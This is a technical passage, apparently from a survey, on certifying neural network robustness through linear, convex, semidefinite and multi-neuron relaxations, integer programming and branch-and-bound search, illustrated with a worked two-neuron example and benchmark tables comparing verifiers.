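The widths differ little, as expected from two implementations of the same method. Luna's largest advantage is on LinearizeNN, where its intervals are 10% narrower. The averages can depend heavily on a few queries. On CPUs, the average MetaRoom width was 0.16 for both tools over the 95 queries that both finished, compared with about 13 over all 100 on the GPU.

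Much of the difference in time on small networks comes from starting the program. On two tiny networks, Luna needed 0.53 seconds in total and auto_LiRPA about 4.8. This difference would be negligible for a verifier that loads its library once and then computes thousands of bounds. The CIFAR-100 results without a GPU are better evidence that Luna calculates bounds faster. On the queries that both tools completed, Luna averaged 45 seconds and auto_LiRPA 137.

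These comparisons show which library gives narrower intervals, but not how far either is from the true range. Le and colleagues provide a partial check by both bounding their image decoder's error and measuring it over a radio link. Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the largest average pixel error they observed was 0.082, and the certified bound was 0.128. If the radio conditions stayed within the region they analysed, the bound is at most 1.6 times the true worst case. This result depended on training the decoder to respond less strongly to changes in its input. For their largest decoder, that training reduced the bound from more than 1, which is uninformative for pixels between 0 and 1, to 0.08.

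## What relaxing neurons one at a time cannot prove, and what joint constraints add

At ε = 1, the true minimum of the example network's margin over class 2 is 0.5, but the linear bounds cannot prove a lower bound above −0.5, whatever slopes the lower lines have. Two simplifications could cause this gap. The method uses only one lower and one upper line per neuron, and it relaxes each neuron separately from the others. Linear programming removes the first simplification, so any gap that remains comes from the second.

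### The triangle relaxation and its linear program

For an unstable neuron, the lower lines h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z and the upper line h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph on the interval. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used these triangles to build one linear program for a whole network. The affine layers contribute equations, the unstable neurons contribute triangles, and the input box contributes two inequalities per coordinate. Every run of the network on an input in the box satisfies these constraints, so the smallest margin the program allows is a sound lower bound on the true margin. The program uses both lower lines for each unstable neuron, whereas backward substitution has to pick one.

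The triangles depend on l and u. Ehlers first computes these bounds by interval arithmetic, then minimises and maximises each neuron's value in the linear program. He rebuilds the triangles from the narrower intervals and can repeat these steps. He also adds the conditions that a counterexample would have to meet. The resulting intervals need to hold only for counterexamples, which is enough for a proof that none exists.

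In the example, the linear program allows the input (1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 1.5, the height of both upper lines at that input. The margin is then 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the program does not improve on the bound from backward substitution. Any convex set that contains the ReLU's graph also contains the triangle, including the point z = 1, h = 1.5. Every convex relaxation that describes each neuron only by its own pre-activation and output therefore allows h1 + h2 = 3 and cannot certify robustness in this example.

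### Backward substitution and the dual program

Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem in which each feasible solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, proved that a single backward pass through the network produces a feasible dual solution for the triangle program. The pass starts with the margin's coefficients, their signs reversed, and repeats two steps for each hidden layer:

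1. For an unstable neuron, multiply a positive coefficient by u/(u − l) and a negative one by some α between 0 and 1. Keep the coefficient of an active neuron and set that of an inactive neuron to 0.
2. Multiply the vector of coefficients by the transpose of the layer's weight matrix.

For the margin 2.5 − h1 − h2, the pass starts with (1, 1). Step 1 gives (½, ½), and step 2 gives (1, 0) for the two inputs. The bound is the constant 2.5, minus ε times the sum of the absolute input coefficients, plus, for each unstable neuron, l times its positive coefficient from step 1. At ε = 1 this is 2.5 − 1 − 2·½ − 2·½ = −0.5.

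This is backward substitution with the signs reversed, and α is the slope of the lower line. Therefore, given the same intervals for the hidden neurons, no choice of slopes can give a lower bound above the linear program's minimum. Wong and Kolter used the backward pass because it took too long to solve a linear program with a variable for every activation, for each image and each rival class.

### The convex relaxation barrier

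Taking the dual of the original problem, with true ReLUs in place of triangles, does not get past this ceiling. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this dual gives the same bound as the tightest separate relaxation of each layer. Their theorem covers layers in which no two outputs share an input, such as ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, and max pooling over windows that do not overlap.

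They then measured how far the fast methods were from the best bound the framework allows, and how far that bound was from the exact value. Their LP-GREEDY is Wong and Kolter's backward pass. LP-ALL computes the framework's best bound by solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron and one for every rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 years of processor time. For comparison, an exact integer-programming solver with a limit of 3,600 seconds bounded the true robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that have a counterexample in the box.

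The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last two columns give the share of images that each relaxation failed to certify.

| Training | ε | True robust error | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16 to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43 to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| on PGD attacks | 0.03 | 4.18 to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
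| on PGD attacks | 0.1 | 16.25 to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| on Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| on Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the first row, LP-ALL certified almost 9% more of the test images than LP-GREEDY. But the true error is at most 13.48%, so about 13% of the images are robust ones that no method in the framework can certify. The gap nearly disappears for the network in the last row, which was trained to suit such bounds.

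Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest radius at which PGD found a counterexample, using ten images from each dataset. The PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, and 1.5 to 2 times for all the CIFAR-10 networks. PGD can miss the nearest counterexample, so these ratios may overstate how loose the certified radii are, and ten images is a small sample. The exact solver's results in the table are stronger evidence for the barrier.

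They list three sources of looseness. First, the relaxation lets the pre-activations in a layer take any combination of values from their intervals. Second, loose intervals in one layer loosen those in the next. Third, each unstable neuron adds its own error. In the example network the intervals are exact, so only the first and third can apply.

### Two neurons together

The intervals [−2, 2] allow both pre-activations to equal 2, but no input achieves this. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2, the pair satisfies |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2 throughout the input box. This inequality defines a diamond with half the area of the square that the two intervals span.

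For any ReLU, 2h − z = |z|. Adding this equation for the two neurons turns the diamond into a linear constraint on inputs and outputs together:

2·h1 + 2·h2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2.

Substituting z1 + z2 = 2·x1 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2. The margin over class 2 is therefore at least 0.5, which is its exact minimum, so the input is certified. For a box of radius ε, the bound becomes 2.5 − 2ε, which raises the certified radius from 0.833 to the true limit of 1.25.

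*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of constraint with an example that has the same two pre-activations. The task is to prove that h1 + 2·h2 never exceeds 4. DeepPoly gives an upper bound of 5, the triangle program does no better, and the joint constraint gives 4.

### Computing joint constraints

Singh and colleagues' verifier, kPoly, finds such constraints without knowing the diamond in advance:

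1. It divides the unstable neurons of a layer into groups of k, putting the neurons with the largest triangles together.
2. For each group, it uses DeepPoly to bound every sum of pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. For two neurons, these bounds are the four interval ends and the four sides of the diamond.
3. It splits the resulting set according to the sign of each pre-activation. Every ReLU in the group is linear on each piece.
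4. It computes the convex hull of all the pieces, the smallest convex set that contains them, and adds the hull's inequalities to the linear program.

*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes the last two steps as mapping extra bounds on the pre-activations to bounds on the outputs.

A group of k neurons requires 3^k − 1 bounds in step 2 and up to 2^k pieces in step 3. For k = 3, that is 26 bounds and up to 8 pieces; for k = 5, it is 242 and up to 32. The hull has 2k dimensions, and the time to compute it can grow exponentially with k. kPoly therefore computes hulls directly only for groups of two or three, and covers larger groups by combining the hulls of their subsets.

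Singh and colleagues measured the benefit of joint constraints on an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons at ε = 0.015. The box around the output had a volume of 4.5 × 10^14 when each neuron had its own triangle relaxation, 5.1 × 10^7 when neurons were relaxed in pairs, and 3.0 × 10^5 when they were relaxed in groups of three. The box has ten dimensions, one per logit, so these volumes correspond to typical interval widths of about 29, 5.9 and 3.5. The reduction in width is still large, but much smaller than the reduction in volume.

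Groups that do not overlap miss any dependency between neurons in different groups. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) lets the groups overlap, typically with three to five neurons in each, so a neuron can share constraints with several sets of others. It also replaces the exact hull with an approximation that takes polynomial time to compute. The method remains sound because the approximate hull still contains every real behaviour, and it can process up to a hundred times as many groups. PRIMA also works for smooth activations. In the best cases among the networks tested, it certified 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks.

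One could keep enlarging the groups until a single group contained the whole network. The convex hull of all the network's behaviours would give exact bounds, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull. But *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out that finding this hull is no easier than the original verification problem.

### Cutting planes

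A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. For example, h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + x1 is a cut because it excludes the point h1 = h2 = 1.5 at the input (1, 0).

Bound propagation can use a cut without a linear-programming solver. For any multiplier β ≥ 0, the term β(h1 + h2 − 1 − x1) is never positive for a real input. Adding it to the margin can only lower the value, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. The sum in the example is

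2.5 − β − (1 − β)(h1 + h2) − β·x1.

For β between 0 and 1, backward substitution gives the bound −0.5 + β. Gradient ascent can therefore adjust β together with the slopes, and the bound reaches the exact value, 0.5, at β = 1.

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification contest, tightens its bounds with two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, according to its developers in the report by Ladner and colleagues. The benefit depends on the query. On 14 image classifiers with Euclidean balls as input regions, Chiu and colleagues compared BICCOS with β-CROWN, a related method that splits queries into cases but adds no cuts. BICCOS certified at most 1.5 percentage points more images on any network. They left out GCP-CROWN because its procedure cannot produce suitable cuts for such regions. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how much cuts help with input boxes.

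Some useful cuts involve only one neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* derives them by relaxing the neuron over its separate inputs instead of their weighted sum. In the example, h1 = max(x1 + x2, 0) satisfies h1 ≤ 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. Similarly, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which again certifies the input.

These inequalities overcome the barrier because they include x2 explicitly, so its terms can cancel between the neurons. In the paper's experiments, a fast method based on such inequalities outperformed the best possible method that uses only triangle relaxations.

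### Semidefinite relaxations

Another way to connect the neurons starts from an exact description of the ReLU:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0.

The equation is quadratic, but a change of variables makes it linear. Let v be the vector that contains 1 and all the network's variables. The matrix vvᵀ contains every product of two variables, so each quadratic condition is linear in its entries. Requiring the matrix to have the form vvᵀ would keep the problem as hard as before. A semidefinite relaxation instead requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues, which makes the problem convex. Raghunathan and colleagues applied this relaxation to ReLU networks in 2018.

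The matrix includes the product h1·h2, so it can represent dependencies between the neurons. To see the effect in the example, write s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2. Adding the quadratic equations for the two neurons and rearranging gives

(s − x1)² + (d − x2)² = x1² + x2².

The right-hand side is at most 2 in the box at ε = 1, so s is at most x1 + √2, which is at most about 2.414. This is the tightest bound the semidefinite program can prove, and it gives a margin of at least 0.086. That is enough to certify the input, though the two-neuron constraint proves a larger margin.

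| Relaxation of the example network | Highest h1 + h2 at ε = 1 | Margin over class 2 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| intervals (IBP, merged) | 4 | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| triangles | 3 | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| semidefinite | 2.414 | 0.086 | 1.036 |
| joint constraint on both neurons | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Salman and colleagues note that triangle relaxations can be tighter than semidefinite ones, for instance when a layer has only one neuron. The main obstacle to using semidefinite relaxations is their size, because 10,000 variables already produce a matrix with 100 million entries. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of full semidefinite methods at about 10,000 neurons, even with recent solvers and hardware.

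### Euclidean balls

The semidefinite calculation becomes exact if the input region is a disc instead of a square. In a disc of radius ρ, x1² + x2² ≤ ρ², so s ≤ x1 + ρ ≤ 2ρ, and the network reaches 2ρ at (ρ, 0). Linear bounds allow 2.414ρ for the same disc, because they treat each pre-activation as ranging over [−√2·ρ, √2·ρ] independently of the other.

This loss grows with the number of dimensions n, because the corners of the box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is about 55.

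SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) combines semidefinite relaxation with backward substitution. For each layer, it keeps both an ellipsoid and intervals around the pre-activations. The linear bounds need to hold only where the ellipsoid overlaps the box formed by the intervals, so their constants can be tighter. The method takes the slopes from α-CROWN and adds one multiplier for the ellipsoid, which avoids solving a large semidefinite program.

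To run fast, SDP-CROWN requires each ellipsoid's axes to be parallel to the coordinate axes. A weight matrix usually rotates and stretches its input set, so SDP-CROWN has to enclose the result in a new, larger ellipsoid. If the matrix stretches some directions much more than others, the new ellipsoid can be far too wide in the directions where the result is narrow.

Affine-image SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2026, also keeps the rotated set itself, representing it as the image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under Wx + b. For a ball of inputs, this describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. Errors from earlier layers carry over to later ones, but the affine map adds none. The method also optimises the slopes directly instead of taking them from α-CROWN.

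Keeping the rotated set normally requires checking that a number σ is at least as large as every eigenvalue of a large symmetric matrix. The method instead checks that σ is at least as large as every row total, where a row's total is its diagonal entry plus the absolute values of its other entries. This is sufficient because no eigenvalue exceeds the largest row total, but it is sometimes stricter than necessary. Adjustable weights on the rows and columns reduce this excess strictness. In convolutional layers, most of the matrix entries are zero, which saves time and memory.

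Chiu and colleagues tested both versions on networks trained with and without Lipschitz regularisation, which limits how much a change in the input can change the output. The table shows verified accuracy, the percentage of test images that are correctly classified and certified within a ball of Euclidean radius ρ. The last column gives an upper limit on verified accuracy, obtained from PGD attacks.

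| Network | ρ | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, regularised | 1.0 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 44 | 50.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge, regularised | 0.3 | 0 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, regularised | 24/255 | 0 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, regularised | 8/255 | 2.5 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 72.5 |
| MNIST CNN-small, ordinary training | 0.15 | 3 | 42 | 69 | 98 |
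| MNIST CNN-small, adversarial training | 0.25 | 0 | 33 | 90.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, ordinary training | 8/255 | 5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, adversarial training | 32/255 | 0.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, adversarial training | 32/255 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 53 |

On the regularised networks, SDP-CROWN was already close to the limit in most cases. A much simpler method, which multiplies the largest stretching factors of the weight matrices to bound how far the logits can move, also did well. It certified 77% of images on the regularised MNIST ConvLarge network, where α-CROWN certified none. On the five networks without regularisation, the simple method certified no images, and the affine-image version gained 17 to 57.5 percentage points over SDP-CROWN.

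The more precise methods take longer. On CNN-A-Adv, α-CROWN averaged 2.5 seconds per image, SDP-CROWN 8 seconds and the affine-image version 25 seconds. Splitting queries into cases raised the affine-image version's verified accuracy on that network from 39.5% to 49% and took 49 seconds on average.

### A function that triangles cannot bound exactly

A different network for the same function can have tighter bounds, so the barrier might seem to be only a matter of finding the right network. For some functions no such network exists. The maximum of two numbers a and b, each between 0 and 1, is a simple case. A ReLU network can compute it as

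b + max(a − b, 0).

The pre-activation a − b lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle relaxation allows the neuron to output 0.5 when a = b = 1. The upper bound is then 1.5, although the maximum is never above 1.

No other network with one hidden layer that computes max(a, b) gets a tighter bound. The slope of max(a, b) changes along the line a = b, so some neurons must switch on or off along that line. Each of them adds c·max(s(a − b), 0) or c·max(s(b − a), 0) to the output, with s > 0. The products c·s must add up to 1 to give the right change in slope, so the positive ones add up to at least 1. At a = b = 1, the triangle relaxation lets each neuron with positive c contribute an extra c·s/2. These extra amounts total at least 0.5, so the relaxation cannot exclude an output of 1.5.

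Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *On the Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations*, give the general result for the maximum of d numbers. They show that a multi-neuron relaxation can bound some ReLU network computing this function exactly, while no single-neuron relaxation can do so for any such network. "Single-neuron" here has to mean a relaxation that uses only the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs. If the relaxation of h = max(a − b, 0) keeps a and b separate, it includes the inequality h ≤ 1 − b, so b + h is at most 1, the exact maximum.

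## Exact answers: integer programming and branch and bound

A relaxation is loose because it covers both states of a ReLU, active and inactive, with one convex set. An exact method treats the states as separate cases. The neuron is linear in each case, so it causes no error, but n unstable neurons can have up to 2^n combinations of states. Integer programming and branch and bound both search these combinations and try to rule out many at once.

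### One binary variable for each unstable neuron

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues encode an unstable ReLU, whose pre-activation z lies between l and u, with one binary variable a that is either 0 or 1:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with the first line gives h = z and z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the second inequality becomes h ≤ 0, which with the first line gives h = 0 and z ≤ 0. The two values of a therefore reproduce the two halves of the ReLU's graph exactly. A neuron that keeps one state throughout the box needs no binary variable.

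A solver such as Gurobi starts by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on h then combine into h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the triangle relaxation. The solver's first bound on the example network's margin over class 2 at ε = 1 is therefore −0.5, the same as in the triangle program. The solver then picks a binary variable, solves one linear program with a = 0 and another with a = 1, and keeps branching this way until its bounds are tight enough to answer the question.

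The first bound depends heavily on l and u. Some encodings use one large constant M in place of u and −l for every neuron, which avoids computing them. With both binary variables relaxed, the upper line becomes h ≤ (z + M)/2, and the bound on the margin over class 2 is 1.5 − M. This is −0.5 again with M = 2, the exact limit of both pre-activations, but −98.5 with M = 100. The final answer is the same, but with the larger M the solver must fix more variables before its bounds can rule anything out. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier slowed down for this reason when its neuron bounds covered the whole valid input range instead of the box.

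Choosing M too small is worse because it makes the result wrong. With M = 1, the encoding would exclude the input (1, 1), where h1 = 2, and the computed maximum of y2 would be 3 instead of 4.

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN takes l and u from its optimised linear bounds and passes the encoding to an integer programming solver, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

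### Sherlock: local search and an integer program in turn

A single integer program could compute the maximum of an output directly, but Dutta and colleagues found this expensive. Their tool Sherlock uses the integer program only to answer a yes-or-no question:

1. Start at a sample point in the input region.
2. Compute the gradient and the set of inputs on which the same neurons are active. The network is affine on this set, so a linear program finds its best point. Repeat from there until the output stops rising, and call the value reached v.
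3. Ask an integer program whether any input in the region produces an output of at least v + δ.
4. If it finds such an input, go back to step 2 from that input. If it proves that none exists, return v + δ as the upper bound.

The network produces v, so the answer exceeds the true maximum by at most δ. Each return to step 2 raises v by at least δ, so the loop ends after a finite number of rounds. The same procedure with the directions reversed gives the lower end of the range.

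For the logit y2 with ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, a local search started at (−0.5, 0) stops at v = 0 because gradient ascent cannot move from that point. The integer program then searches for an input with y2 ≥ 0.1 and might return (0, −0.2), where y2 = 0.2. Only h2 is active there, so y2 equals x1 − x2 on the triangle containing that input, and the linear program moves to the corner (1, −1), where y2 = 2.

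At this corner the pre-activation of h1 is exactly 0. Dutta and colleagues count such a neuron as active, so the next step uses the neighbouring triangle, where y2 = 3·x1 + x2. The search then reaches (1, 1), which gives y2 = 4. No input gives 4.1, so Sherlock returns 4.1 (in general, 4 + δ).

The solver has to branch to prove that last step. With both binary variables relaxed, y2 can be as high as 5. Once the solver fixes the variable for h2 at either 0 or 1, y2 can be at most 4.

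Sherlock took just under ten minutes for a network with two inputs and six layers of 250 neurons, using δ = 0.001. The number of neurons alone does not reliably predict difficulty, however. Dutta and colleagues also tested Sherlock on random networks, generating 100 for each setting and allowing 20 minutes per network. With ten inputs and five layers of 50 neurons, Sherlock solved 99 of them when about 5% of the weights were non-zero, 8 when 20% were, and none when half were.

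They also tested a digit classifier with 350 hidden neurons by varying a 5-by-10-pixel block in the corner of an image of a five. The logit for five stayed between 9.62 and 13.4, while no other logit exceeded 5.71. These ranges pass Test A, so no change to the block can alter the predicted digit.

### Merging neurons before solving

Making the network smaller also reduces the number of binary variables. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) merges groups of neurons within a layer and gives the connections intervals of weights instead of single numbers. The output range of the resulting "interval neural network" contains that of the original network, so any bound on its outputs also holds for the original.

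If a group of n neurons feeds another group, the new weight interval runs from n times the smallest weight between the groups to n times the largest. For example, if two neurons feed two others with weights 7, 8, 10 and 11, the interval is [14, 22]. The factor n is necessary because a merged neuron has the average value of its group, while the next layer adds up all the values. If two neurons each output 1 and the next neuron adds them with weight 1, the sum is 2. Without the factor, the merged neuron would contribute only 1, and the enclosure would not contain the true output.

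The proof relies on ReLU outputs being non-negative. For n non-negative values v_i, the sum Σw_i·v_i equals the average of the v_i multiplied by some number between n·min w_i and n·max w_i. Non-negativity also keeps the integer program linear. The two ends of each weight interval give the smallest and largest sums, so the program doesn't need a variable for each uncertain weight, which would have to be multiplied by another variable.

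Merging h1 and h2 in the example network gives a single neuron max(x1 + w·x2, 0) with w anywhere in [−1, 1]. At ε = 1 its value is at most 2. The weights 2 and 1 in the formula for y2 become the interval [2, 4], so the upper bound on y2 is 8, which is looser than IBP's bound of 6. Because merging loses precision, it is worthwhile only when the solver cannot handle the original network.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested such a case, an aircraft collision avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Gurobi did not finish on the full encoding but did finish on merged networks, although its running time rose sharply as the number of merged neurons increased from 2 to 32. They grouped the neurons at random, and at the coarsest setting the upper bound varied by a factor of two between groupings. They had no exact range for comparison, so the experiment does not show how far any of these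 bounds was from the true maximum.

### Branch and bound

Integer programming solvers already use branch and bound internally, with a linear program for every case. Dedicated verifiers run the same kind of search with linear bounds, which a GPU can compute for many cases in parallel:

1. Bound the margin from below over the whole box, and stop if the bound is above zero.
2. Otherwise, split the query into two cases that together cover the box.
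3. Bound the margin in each case. Close the cases whose bound is above zero and split the others again.
4. Certify the input when every case is closed.

A split can either fix the state of an unstable neuron (z ≤ 0 in one case and z ≥ 0 in the other) or cut the box in two along an input coordinate. The example network's margin over class 2 at ε = 1 needs two neuron splits. As before, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2.

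| Case | Linear lower bound on the margin | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole box | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.5 | closed |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 | split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | closed |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 | closed |

In the second row h1 is 0, and the relaxation of h2 is tight enough to close the case. In the third row h1 equals z1, which removes its error, but the relaxation of h2 still allows a margin of −0.5 at (1, 1). The second split removes that error too. The three closed cases cover the box, so the margin over class 2 is at least 0.5. IBP already bounded the margin over class 3 below by 0.5, so the input is certified. For general ε the three minima are all 2.5 − 2ε, so the certified radius is 1.25, which is the true limit.

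The same search can find counterexamples. At ε = 1.5, the linear bound for the whole box reaches its minimum at every input with x1 = 1.5. One of these inputs is (1.5, 0), the counterexample that the PGD attack found, so the search ends before any split.

Cutting the box also proves robustness at ε = 1. The half with x1 ≤ 0 has a bound of about 1.17. The other half has a bound of about −0.17, and cutting it at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1. Cutting helps because smaller boxes give narrower pre-activation intervals and so tighter relaxations. Cutting along the wrong coordinate wastes effort. If the first cut is at x2 = 0, both halves have a bound of −0.17, so neither is proved robust.

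Halving each of the n input coordinates once produces 2^n boxes, so splitting the input box suits networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five. Splitting neurons suits image networks, which have many inputs but may also have many stable neurons. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both together.

Splitting ReLU neurons eventually ends, because the network is affine once every neuron's state is fixed. With a smooth activation such as a sigmoid, a verifier can split the input z at any value s, into z ≤ s and z ≥ s, but the function is still curved on each part, so further splits reduce the error without removing it.

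### Multipliers for the split constraints

In the table above, the input at which each linear function reaches its minimum belongs to the case itself. The bounds could therefore ignore the conditions on z1 and z2. In other queries these conditions matter. Suppose we want a lower bound on y2 in the case z1 ≥ 0. There h1 = z1, and with a flat lower line for h2,

y2 ≥ 2·x1 + 2·x2.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole box is −4, at (−1, −1). But z1 = −2 there, so that input is not part of the case.

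β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2021, includes the condition through a multiplier β ≥ 0, much as bound propagation can include a cutting plane. Since z1 is never negative in this case, subtracting β·z1 can only lower the function. The bound becomes the minimum of (2 − β)(x1 + x2) over the box, which is −2·|2 − β|. It rises from −4 at β = 0 to −2 at β = 1 and reaches the true minimum, 0, at β = 2. In the case z1 ≤ 0 the program would add β·z1 instead.

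Splits on neurons in deeper layers are handled the same way. The program adds the β term when its backward pass reaches the split neuron's layer, then substitutes it back to the input with the other terms. Gradient ascent adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes α, and any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop* that without such multipliers, splitting a neuron may not tighten linear bounds at all.

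The method also keeps the speed of linear bounds. On a contest benchmark of residual networks for CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues report that β-CROWN proved 60 properties, out of at most 72 that could be proved. Earlier contest entries proved 39 (Marabou), 43 (ERAN) and 48 (VeriNet). The entries ran on different hardware and differ in other ways, so multipliers account for only part of the advantage.

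### Choosing what to split next

A poor split near the root of the tree slows the search because every case below it includes that split. BaBSR, a common rule for choosing splits, scores each unstable neuron using a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these scores to make a shortlist, tries splitting each neuron on it, and picks the one that gives the best result.

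FSB examines only one level of splits. In the example, splitting on z1 first leaves one case at −0.5, and only a second split shows that the choice was good. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates two levels of splits for each candidate at the top of the tree, then returns to a rule that takes less computation.

One score for choosing which neuron to split is based on how many other neurons become stable in each of the two resulting cases. If the split stabilises *a* neurons in one case and *b* in the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Five neurons in each case give a score of 2.3, while nine in one and one in the other give 0.8. The score favours balanced splits because a very hard case on either side can dominate the running time.

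The simulated splits can also yield new bounds that hold over the whole box. Suppose the example network had a later neuron with pre-activation h1 + h2 − 2.5. Linear bounds at ε = 1 allow it to reach 0.5, so the neuron seems unstable. But h1 + h2 is at most 2 in each closed case of the tree, so the pre-activation is at most −0.5 everywhere in the box. The verifier can then treat the neuron as inactive for the rest of the search.

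Davis and colleagues use this step in Marabou, a successor to Reluplex that runs on CPUs, but not in α,β-CROWN. They call it unsound there because tighter intervals for one layer can loosen CROWN's later bounds. But reasoning by cases is valid for any sound bounds, so the risk seems to be slower progress rather than a false proof.

The benefit of lookahead varies with the verifier and the benchmark:

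- In Marabou with BaBSR, the number of solved queries on a benchmark of activation patterns rose from 30 to 47 out of 235, the paper's largest gain. Other settings of the lookahead solved between 36 and 47, with no clear trend, so part of the gain may be luck.
- With Marabou's own branching rule, the number solved on a benchmark of computer-system networks rose from 82 to 94 out of 120. On the MNIST networks the changes were small, and two combinations of network and rule solved slightly fewer queries.
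- In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved one more query on each of two benchmarks and the same number on the other four. For properties whose proof needed branch and bound, the average speedup was 15 to 24%.

Simulation takes time, so it speeds up only hard queries. In Marabou, lookahead raised the time for one easy query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds but cut the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

### Shrinking the cases

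Most verifiers compute intervals for the hidden neurons only once, at the start, because recomputing them for each case takes too long. Deep in the tree, the cases are much smaller, but the relaxations still use the original wide intervals. Clip-and-Verify (Zhou and colleagues) updates these intervals by reusing linear functions that the verifier has already computed.

In the example at ε = 1, the bound on the margin over the whole box is 0.5 − x1. It is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5, so those inputs are safe and any counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0.5. The verifier can therefore clip the box to 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, leaving x2 unchanged. On this smaller box, both pre-activations range over [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2], and the new bound on the margin is 0.1, which certifies the input without any splits.

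In general, suppose the remaining inputs must satisfy a·x + c ≤ 0. For a coordinate with a_i > 0, the inequality gives the new upper limit

x_i ≤ −(c + the smallest possible sum of the other terms)/a_i.

A negative a_i gives a lower limit in the same way. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. The result is the smallest box that contains the remaining inputs. If the lower limit of a coordinate exceeds its upper limit, no input remains and the case needs no further branching. The inequality can come from the output bound, as here, or from the condition on a split neuron.

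Complete clipping keeps the inequality instead of reducing it to a box. It minimises each selected neuron's linear bound over the inputs that satisfy the inequality. With a single inequality, there is only one multiplier β, and sorting the values of β at which a coefficient changes sign gives the best one exactly. With several inequalities, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time. Each round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi needed 2.47 seconds for comparable accuracy even when limited to ten iterations.

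Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on three benchmarks where verifiers usually split the input box. Each entry gives the total number of cases and total time for the properties the verifier proved.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (controller stability) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
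| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

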